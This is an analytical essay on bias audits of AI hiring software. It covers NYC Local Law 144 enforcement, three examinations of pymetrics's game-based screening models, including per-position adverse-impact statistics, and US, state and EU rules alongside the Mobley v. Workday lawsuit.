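The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have posted an audit that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation and so can't count the employers that don't comply.

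An employer may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. Employers have a financial incentive to do this. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost at most $547,500, while publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In a hypothetical example, if 100 employers commissioned audits, 30 found a low ratio and 20 of those withheld it, the public would see low ratios in 10 of 80 audits (12.5%) instead of 30%. Nobody knows how often employers withhold audits.

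Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom may explain why nearly all the audits they found had good ratios. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the 13 distinct reports in that study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. This is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' own finding that 53% of audits include a ratio below 0.8, because each audit can contain many ratios. If an audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations) and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, then 61% of audits will have at least one below 0.8. The 53% figure also shows that many employers publish unflattering results rather than withholding them.

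### Enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, which is a weak method when applicants cannot know how much an employer relies on its software. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement actions. Gerchick and colleagues still knew of none when they published their study in June 2025.

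The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings that December. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". When the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The agency had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

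The 17 potential violations the Comptroller found are unproven, and more than one may concern the same company. A low impact ratio alone would not count as one, because the law doesn't prohibit low ratios. The comparison suggests that the city's reviews were superficial and missed possible violations of the auditing and publication rules. It doesn't show how many of the tools were biased, and better enforcement of these rules would not fix the problems with the median or supply the missing demographic data.

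DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller blamed the weak reviews on DCWP's failure to follow procedures such as using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which Timko and Schmidt also report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DCWP's promises include training staff to handle complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with null compliance, because the agency would not have to rely on the employer's description of how a recruiter uses a ranking.

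The agency now has more capacity to act. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. But most of its main warnings concern pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the agency's effort will go to hiring.

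### The case for the law

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls Local Law 144 "first-in-the-nation", and Wright and colleagues describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city could not directly regulate software vendors based elsewhere, so it imposed the duties on employers. Before the law, most employers had little reason to publish any of these figures.

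The law also gave auditors a common metric, the impact ratio, which is easy to calculate and explain. Employment lawyers have used it since the 1970s. If every vendor chose its own measure, buyers would have trouble comparing products, and each vendor could pick the measure that made its tool look best. ManpowerGroup's matched-resume audit illustrates the risk, because it uses the name "impact ratio" for a different measure. But a common metric is useful only if auditors apply it the same way, and more than half of the published audits contain ratios that the rule's formula can't produce.

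The strongest argument for the law may be the public record it created. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the random test data and duplicated results only because employers had to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with increasing public information about hiring tools and creating a market where auditors can try out methods. Columbia News Service found that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who took over were fairer than the software.

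A public record may also leave applicants worse informed than if they had read nothing. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the published version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

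Many of these problems have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to a public repository in a standard format and register it before using a tool. They also want auditors to explain how they combined data and to analyze the missing answers. If the repository included the original scores with names removed, outside researchers could calculate impact ratios at an employer's real cutoff instead of at the median.

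## Outcome data from a hiring vendor

Outside researchers rarely see the scores behind a published bias audit, but the vendor pymetrics has let two university teams examine its system, and its own researchers have also published results. The company scores how applicants play online games, not their resumes, so its data can't show how biased any embedding ranker is. The three examinations do show how much an audit's result depends on what the examiner counts. The first two found that pymetrics met the four-fifths rule, while the most recent, which used by far the most data, found dozens of positions where it did not.

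### From games to a recommendation

An employer that uses pymetrics asks at least 50 successful employees in a role to play 12 or 16 short games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Pymetrics then trains a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other people who have played. Applicants for the role play the same games, and the model scores each of them from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 normally counts as a recommendation, and employers typically reject everyone else.

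The model never receives a name, a college or a hobby, but how someone plays can still be a proxy. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the newest study, gives the example of a balloon-popping game that measures risk tolerance. Someone living at the poverty line may be cautious for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. Bana also suspects that many of the workforces used for training were not very diverse, though the researchers could not check this.

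### An audit the company paid for

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of vendors, quotes pymetrics's claim that its assessment "does not show bias against women or minority respondents". In 2020 the company paid a team at Northeastern University to check how it tests its models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls this a cooperative audit because the company knew about it and gave the auditors its source code. The lead auditor is Christo Wilson, not the Wilson who tested embedding models with Caliskan.

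The auditors took several steps to stay independent. The money went to the university as a grant and arrived in full before they delivered their findings. They published the contract and the budget, kept their choice of tests secret, and retained the right to publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university team wrote up the audit's methods and results.

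Before pymetrics releases a model, it tests the model on a reference group, usually more than 10,000 past players who have reported their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The model must meet the four-fifths rule both when the top half passes and when the top 30% does. If no model meets this standard and predicts well enough, the company releases none.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code did this correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding the system manipulated employee data, but failed. A data scientist could have manually skipped the test, but a second data scientist had to review the work against a checklist of more than 100 questions. The auditors found that game data was missing more often in some groups than in others. They repeated the bias test with several ways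 of filling in the missing data, and the model they examined still passed at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, but the audit had important limits. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Most importantly, they did not audit the checks that pymetrics runs on real applicants after a model goes into use. Their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits its section on model training at the company's request, although the joint paper includes a shorter description of the training.

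The audit is therefore good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it claimed to run. It does not show whether a model that passes on the reference group would also pass on the people who apply for a particular job. The auditors raised this issue themselves, because the reference group consists of earlier applicants to other companies, from many countries and occupations.

### The company's own average

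Researchers at pymetrics later published results from 60 models that the company had built for 26 North American employers. The models screened about 400,000 real candidates in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers concluded that building a model to reduce disparities does reduce them.

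Bommasani and colleagues describe this analysis as pooled across positions and employers, but the company calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more minority candidates. Like pooling, averaging can hide low ratios, so an average of 0.93 doesn't show that every model met the four-fifths rule. The company also reported that the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 52 models with enough Black candidates. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve around 0.93, about one in ten would have been below 0.8, or five of the 52 models. Some of that spread is chance, so the true number could be lower.

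The company's researchers also reasonably compare pymetrics with the standardized tests that large employers have used for decades. On traditional intelligence tests, the reported gap between Black and white averages is typically about one standard deviation. If 58% of white applicants passed such a test, only about 21% of Black applicants would, a ratio of 0.37. An employer that replaced such a test with pymetrics would probably have reduced its adverse impact, even if the ratios for some positions were still below 0.8.

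### 1,746 positions examined separately

Bommasani and colleagues obtained much more data, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. When they pooled the data, they got the same reassuring result as the company. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

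They then calculated the ratios for each position separately, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap between the group's selection rate and the highest group's was statistically significant. To test for significance, they used

$$z=\frac{s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{group}}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{high}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{group}}}\right)}}$$

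where the *s* terms are the two selection rates, the *n* terms are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups together. A *z* of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level.

With hundreds of positions, some will pass that level by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit based on its rank. With 772 positions, the limit is 0.05 × 1/772 for the smallest *p*-value, 0.05 × 2/772 for the next, and so on. Every result up to the last one within its limit counts as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of these results should be false alarms.

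| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

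After correction, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Enough data meant at least 30 applicants who reported their race. The other 974 positions are excluded because including them would count them as cleared and lower the figure to 4.7%. A regulator investigating one employer has only a handful of positions to consider and might reasonably start from the uncorrected results.

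News reports and summaries have often confused applications with applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for a general audience, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

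If the models had recommended Black applicants in these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have advanced, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the disparity, because the top group in each position often has the highest rate partly by luck. Even so, the disparity is much larger than a marginal failure to meet the 0.8 threshold.

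Computer and mathematical jobs had one of the highest rates of adverse impact against Black applicants, at 16.7% of positions, compared with 3.1% in sales. Adverse impact by sex alone was much less common, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men. However, when the researchers combined race and sex, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to do, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase comes from comparing each group with the best-performing of a larger number of groups.

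### How pooling hides a gap

Two positions are enough to show how a disparity can disappear. In this invented example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for each:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Warehouse | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 for white applicants |
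| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each position falls well short of the four-fifths rule, but in opposite directions, so the pooled ratio shows no disparity. Favoring Black applicants for warehouse jobs does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

The researchers' table suggests something other than cancellation, although Bana tells Smith that cancellation is roughly what they found. If large gaps in favor of white applicants were canceling large gaps in favor of Black applicants, many positions should show adverse impact against white applicants, but only four do. Dilution probably explains more. Suppose nine positions recommend 55% of both groups and a tenth recommends 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. With equal numbers of applicants everywhere, the pooled rates are 55.5% and 52.5%, and the ratio is 0.95, although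 the tenth position has a ratio of 0.50.

With dilution, Black applicants lose out overall, mostly in a minority of positions that the vendor could find and fix. If the gaps canceled instead, the vendor's models would be treating the groups about equally overall, and the problem to fix would be which jobs each group was steered toward.

Neither analysis requires new data, because the company already knew which position each person had applied for. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's published example of an audit appears to merge several employers' records. An auditor who follows that example could miss the 82 positions.

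### What splitting the data costs

The case for position-level analysis has a serious practical weakness, which is that most positions don't have enough applicants. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applicants needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

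where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose an employer advances 10% of white applicants and 8% of Black applicants, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636, the squared difference is 0.0004, and *n* comes to about 3,200 in each group. Few single jobs attract 3,200 Black applicants. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications from everyone combined.

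The company's high selection rates make gaps easier to detect. Detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 50%, the same ratio of 0.8, takes only about 385 applicants per group, but many positions had fewer. If a position had 30 Black applicants and 300 white applicants, and the model recommended 58% of the white applicants, the Black selection rate would have to be as low as 32% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The correction for multiple tests lowers that threshold further. A position with a ratio of 0.7 could easily show no significant gap.

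This probably helps explain why a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of Black applications. The 82 positions received an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most 166 for the other positions with enough data. Adverse impact may be more common in large positions, or just easier to detect there. The 10.62% is therefore not a good estimate of how many positions are biased, and positions without a significant result may still be unfair.

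Besides pooling all the data or testing each job alone, auditors can calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps. This prevents differences in who applies to which jobs from distorting the result, though gaps in opposite directions still cancel out. Auditors can also measure how much the gaps vary between jobs and subtract the variation expected from chance, as Kline and colleagues did for employers. That would show whether some jobs have large gaps, even when there is too little data to identify which ones.

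### Rejected by every employer

An applicant turned down by one company can normally get a new evaluation from another, but this may not happen if both use the same vendor. pymetrics stores each applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days, so playing its games badly once can affect every application made through pymetrics for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that more than one employer used. Two employers using the same model will always give an applicant the same score.

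To measure the effect, the researchers looked at people who applied to several positions and counted how many received no recommendation at all. They compared this with an independence baseline, the rate that would result if each position kept its own rejection rate but its decisions were unrelated to the others'. For an applicant to *k* positions with selection rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the baseline is

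$$P(\text{rejected by all})=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

Suppose three positions have recommendation rates of 50%, 60% and 70%. If the decisions were independent, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, of applicants would be rejected for all three. If applicants were ranked in the same order for every position, the figure would be 30%, because anyone rejected for the position with the 70% rate would also be rejected for the other two.

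Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if every position had that rejection rate and decisions were independent, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected for all ten, compared with almost nobody if decisions were independent. The evidence from four applications is much stronger because it covers far more people.

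The excess is real, but the shared vendor may not have caused all of it. Some applicants are stronger than others, so employers who judged them well would tend to agree even without a shared vendor. Suppose half of all applicants have a 78% chance of passing at every position and the other half have a 38% chance, which averages to 58%. Even if every employer decided independently, all four would reject 7.5% of applicants, more than twice the simple baseline.

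Bommasani and colleagues try to answer this with data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, where the baseline predicted repeated rejections accurately. They infer that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing to employers, which left no strong or weak candidates for employers to agree about. Many real applicants to the same 108 firms might have been rejected repeatedly even without any shared software.

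A simulation gives a better idea of how similar the models are. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Every one of them was recommended by at least 52 models. Because people don't apply to 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with those the person had actually applied to. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made their decisions independently. The models agree more than they would by chance, but they are far from identical.

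### Missing race data and unknown job performance

Only 40% of the applicants reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected people of unknown race and had to exclude positions with too few answers. For any one position, as in New York's audits, the missing answers could make the ratio too high or too low.

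Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a consistent benchmark for such data, but not all 82 positions can be counted as potential violations of US law.

The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work. Showing adverse impact doesn't require one, but without it nobody can say whether a model rejected good candidates or whether the games measured something relevant to the job. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* proposes adjusting disparities for differences in risk, or in hiring for expected productivity, but notes that estimating these differences requires an outcome. Rejected applicants have no such outcome. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of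 applicants past the software and see how they fare, which would supply the missing data but require some extra interviews.

How employers used the recommendations is also unknown. Some divided applicants into three or five tiers instead of two. An employer that interviewed only the top tier may have had a larger gap than the study reports, while one that ignored the recommendations may have had no gap. The study also does not compare the results with what the same employers would have done without pymetrics. Stanford HAI writes that the results show hiring tools "increase racial bias", but the data do not establish this.

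### Why there is only one study like this

The independent study was possible because pymetrics agreed to it, under a contract that let the researchers publish whatever they found. The company had 30 days to review each paper and could demand only the removal of confidential information. In return, the researchers agreed not to share the data and to delete it when their access ended in December 2025. They have released their code, but another team would have to get the data from the company to check the analysis of the 82 positions.

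More outcome data may be difficult to get. Pymetrics changed hands in 2022, and its current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026). Other vendors have little reason to volunteer their data. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, based on a sample of 18 vendors, found that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods. A vendor that saw pymetrics make headlines for racial disparities after opening its records would probably decide it was safer not to share its own.

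Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their work may discourage voluntary data sharing, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. The proposal seems right to me in principle, but researchers would need more than scores. They would also need applicants' race and sex, which many employers do not collect, and the identity of each position, without which they could only repeat the pooled analysis.

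### What carries over to embedding rankers

The case for examining each position separately is even stronger for an embedding ranker. The effect of a name or a choice of verbs depends on the job's vector, so the same model can favor men for one job and women for another. These opposite gaps would cancel in a pooled audit, as in the finance and warehouse example. They seem to have been rare at pymetrics, however.

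Splitting the data is also a bigger problem when fewer applicants advance. pymetrics recommended 58% of applicants in an average position, while an audit of a ranker that shortlists the top 10% needs thousands of applicants per group to detect the same impact ratio. If scores followed bell curves like those in the earlier examples, a cutoff that advanced 10% of white applicants would also lower pymetrics's pooled ratio from 0.90 to about 0.77.

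A vendor of embedding software could make up for a shortage of applicants by scoring all its stored resumes against every job description, much as pymetrics ran its sample through 495 models. With 50,000 resumes from each group, even a small gap in a single job would be easy to measure. But most of those people never applied for the job, so the results may not hold for actual applicants. Pymetrics's models had to pass a bias test on a large reference group before release, and some still had adverse impact among real applicants. The vendor would need to check for gaps among actual applicants as well as in the stored resumes.

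Repeated rejection could also happen with embeddings. If many employers use the same off-the-shelf model, a resume it places far from one accounting job will probably be far from the next one too, and an applicant penalized for an unusual name would face the same penalty at each employer. Nobody has published a measurement of this. The effect might be weaker than at pymetrics, because applicants can rewrite a resume between applications and each employer has its own job description, filters and competing candidates. It might also be harder to notice, since employers that buy from different vendors may not know they are using the same embedding model.

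These percentages do not carry over to embedding-based resume rankers. pymetrics trains a separate model for each role on the employer's own staff and rejects models that fail its bias test, while an off-the-shelf embedding model has not been trained or tested this way. The pymetrics games also contain no names, pronouns or colleges. Embedding rankers are not necessarily worse, though, because resumes include qualifications that a balloon game does not.

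## What other laws and the courts require to be measured

Outside New York City, the laws that apply to resume-ranking software mostly ban discrimination without requiring anyone to publish a measurement of it. Some call for private records or tests, and others encourage testing by letting employers cite it in their defense. None of the laws below requires a public report of how a ranker treats each group at the cutoff an employer actually uses.

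| Law | Measurement it calls for | Who normally sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Yearly adverse-impact check for each job | The employer, and federal agencies on request |
| California rules (2025) | None, but testing counts as evidence | A court, if someone sues |
| Illinois HB 3773 | None | Nobody |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No set metric | Nobody outside the company |
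| Connecticut SB 5 | None, but testing may count as evidence | The state's human rights commission, if someone complains |
| EU AI Act | Vendor's own bias checks and test reports | Regulators on request |

A lawsuit can in principle force a company to hand over data that no audit law covers, but the largest such case, *Mobley v. Workday*, has so far given outsiders little to examine.

### Federal guidelines and the retreat from them

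Under the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, employers with more than 100 employees should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year. The check covers sex and every racial or ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or the relevant workforce. It suits a ranker better than New York's median-based measure because it uses real selection decisions and looks at each job separately. But many jobs have too few applicants for a reliable result, and employers don't have to publish the results.

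The check also applies first to the whole hiring process. If the final selection rates for a job look acceptable, the agencies usually don't expect the employer to examine each step. An embedding model could therefore reject a disproportionate share of Black applicants without attracting attention if a later reranker or recruiter favored the ones who remained.

The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state had required employees seeking promotion to pass a written test. Of the Black candidates, 26 of 48 (54%) passed, compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that this favorable final result did not defeat the claims of the Black candidates who had failed the test. Applicants can therefore challenge a ranker as a separate step,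 but they need data from that step.

Federal agencies have since moved away from such claims. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The EEOC had cited its guidance on assessing adverse impact from hiring software in support of Mobley. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that the agency later deleted that guidance.

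In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three changes the office wants. Courts would presume that a hiring practice is job-related unless it is irrational or arbitrary. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify a less harmful alternative that serves the employer equally well.

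On this reading, a low impact ratio would prove very little about a resume ranker. Software that compares work experience with a job description would almost always count as job-related. The stricter rule on causation would make matched-resume experiments more valuable, since they isolate the effect of a name. But the office wants disparate-impact liability to cover only practices that suggest intentional discrimination, and a name effect in an off-the-shelf model usually doesn't suggest intent. An employer that learned of the effect and kept using the model might have a weaker defense.

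The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, so applicants can still sue under the statute. Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates nevertheless expect discrimination to become harder to prove.

### California, Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado

Several states have passed their own rules, and California's do the most to preserve evidence. The state's Civil Rights Council confirmed in regulations that took effect in October 2025 that an automated system can violate the state's discrimination law, including through a proxy for a protected trait. Employers must keep the system's inputs and outputs for four years. With those records, an expert in a later lawsuit could work out who would have made the shortlist at any cutoff.

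The California rules don't require a bias test, but a court may consider whether the employer ran one, how good and how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded. This rewards careful employers, but an employer that expects bad results may prefer not to test, or to have its lawyers run the test so the results stay confidential.

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, bans the use of AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An employer could delete every zip code and still use an embedding model that responds to colleges, hobbies and verbs, and the law doesn't require a test that would reveal this.

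Since October 2026, employers have not been able to defend themselves under Connecticut's SB 5 by arguing that software made the decision. Mills adds that the state's human rights commission may consider bias testing but doesn't have to. From October 2027, employers must also disclose a tool's purpose, trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. Applicants will learn more about which products rank them, but not how those products treat different groups.

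Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required annual impact assessments, including an analysis of the risk of discrimination. The state postponed that law and then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. Mills describes Colorado's standard as "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That was the standard in the 2024 law, and Mills doesn't make clear how much of it the replacement kept. A duty of care can lead a company to test its software, but the company could choose almost any metric.

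### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more testing than any of these state laws. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk under the Act. The provider, usually the vendor, must examine its training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Its technical documentation must include test reports and the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory effects.

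Under the Act's original schedule, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so sources that give the August 2026 date may be outdated.

A vendor could meet the testing duty with an experiment that would reveal name bias, such as submitting matched resumes to its ranker. But the Act prescribes no impact ratio, cutoff or list of groups, so the vendor could also choose a much weaker test, which can miss bias. Most of the metrics in ManpowerGroup's audit, for example, could not detect a penalty that fell equally on everyone in a group.

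For embeddings, examining the training data is less promising than testing the finished ranker, which is more direct. A vendor that starts from an off-the-shelf model may never see its training text, and nobody could read hundreds of millions of text pairs to predict how the model will respond to "Mohammad". The Act allows vendors, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. That could help avoid the kind of gaps in race data that weaken audits in New York. But the test results go into files for regulators, so applicants and researchers would normally not see them.

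### Mobley's claims and the vendor's liability

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within an hour or outside business hours. His resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs see as a possible indicator of his race, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. If they are right, deleting his name would still have left that indicator on his resume.

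One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes these steps but not the model behind them. Whether Workday uses embeddings in this tool is not public, so the case tests what litigation can uncover about ranking software in general.

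Repeated rejection is weak evidence of bias. Someone with a 2% chance of an offer per application has about a 13% chance of getting no offers from 100 applications, and people with long runs of rejections are more likely to sue. In July 2024, before the plaintiff had to prove the claim, Judge Rita Lin still found it plausible because of the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday trained its software on biased data.

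In the same ruling, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting or advancing candidates to its software. New York's law, by contrast, puts its duties on employers.

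Software that only applies the employer's criteria would not make Workday an agent. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. A vendor of embedding software would have trouble using this defense because, although the employer writes the job description, the vendor's model determines which resumes count as similar to it.

In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law, including those from applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she kept a claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

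### The age-discrimination collective

The age claim has advanced furthest as a group case. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective, a type of group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, ranked or screened but did not recommend. In July 2025, she included people assessed by HiredScore, a company that Workday had acquired, and postponed deciding whether the products differ too much for a single collective.

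Workday argued that its software's effect would vary between employers. Lin answered that such differences are common in large disparate-impact cases and don't defeat a claim if statistics can show an overall effect. This gives the plaintiffs a reason to pool their data. If the harm is concentrated in a small share of jobs, as it was at pymetrics, pooling could make it look minor or hide it altogether.

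Workday then argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing writes that the order is consistent with decades of court decisions. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### What the plaintiffs could not get

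The plaintiffs in the lawsuit asked for the kinds of data that a published bias audit leaves out and have mostly failed to get them. They first asked for the demographic data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the court accepted this in its *Discovery Order* (2025).

A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided two larger disputes. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers selected it for the purpose of legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, so a vendor may advertise its testing and keep the results secret.

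She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts make the customers the owners of that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs had already sent legal demands to some customers, who told them to ask Workday.

Workday did have to hand over reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire. One set, the EEO-1 reports, counts employees by job category, race and sex. These reports leave out rejected applicants and scores, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. According to a PYMNTS summary, Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. That seems to conflict with the account by Maatman and colleagues, unless the two describe different data.

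The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame for the thin record. Two days before their motion for class certification was originally due, they appeared to have done little of the necessary discovery, according to the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*.

Workday denies wrongdoing. It told Sellers (2026), for *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Outsiders can't judge those tests without the results. The testing claim can be compatible with Workday's statement that the demographic data didn't exist, because the request for data concerned particular models and a vendor can test without such data, for example with matched resumes.

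### The motion to break up the collective

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a nationwide class action. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that each employer chooses which features to turn on and whom to reject.

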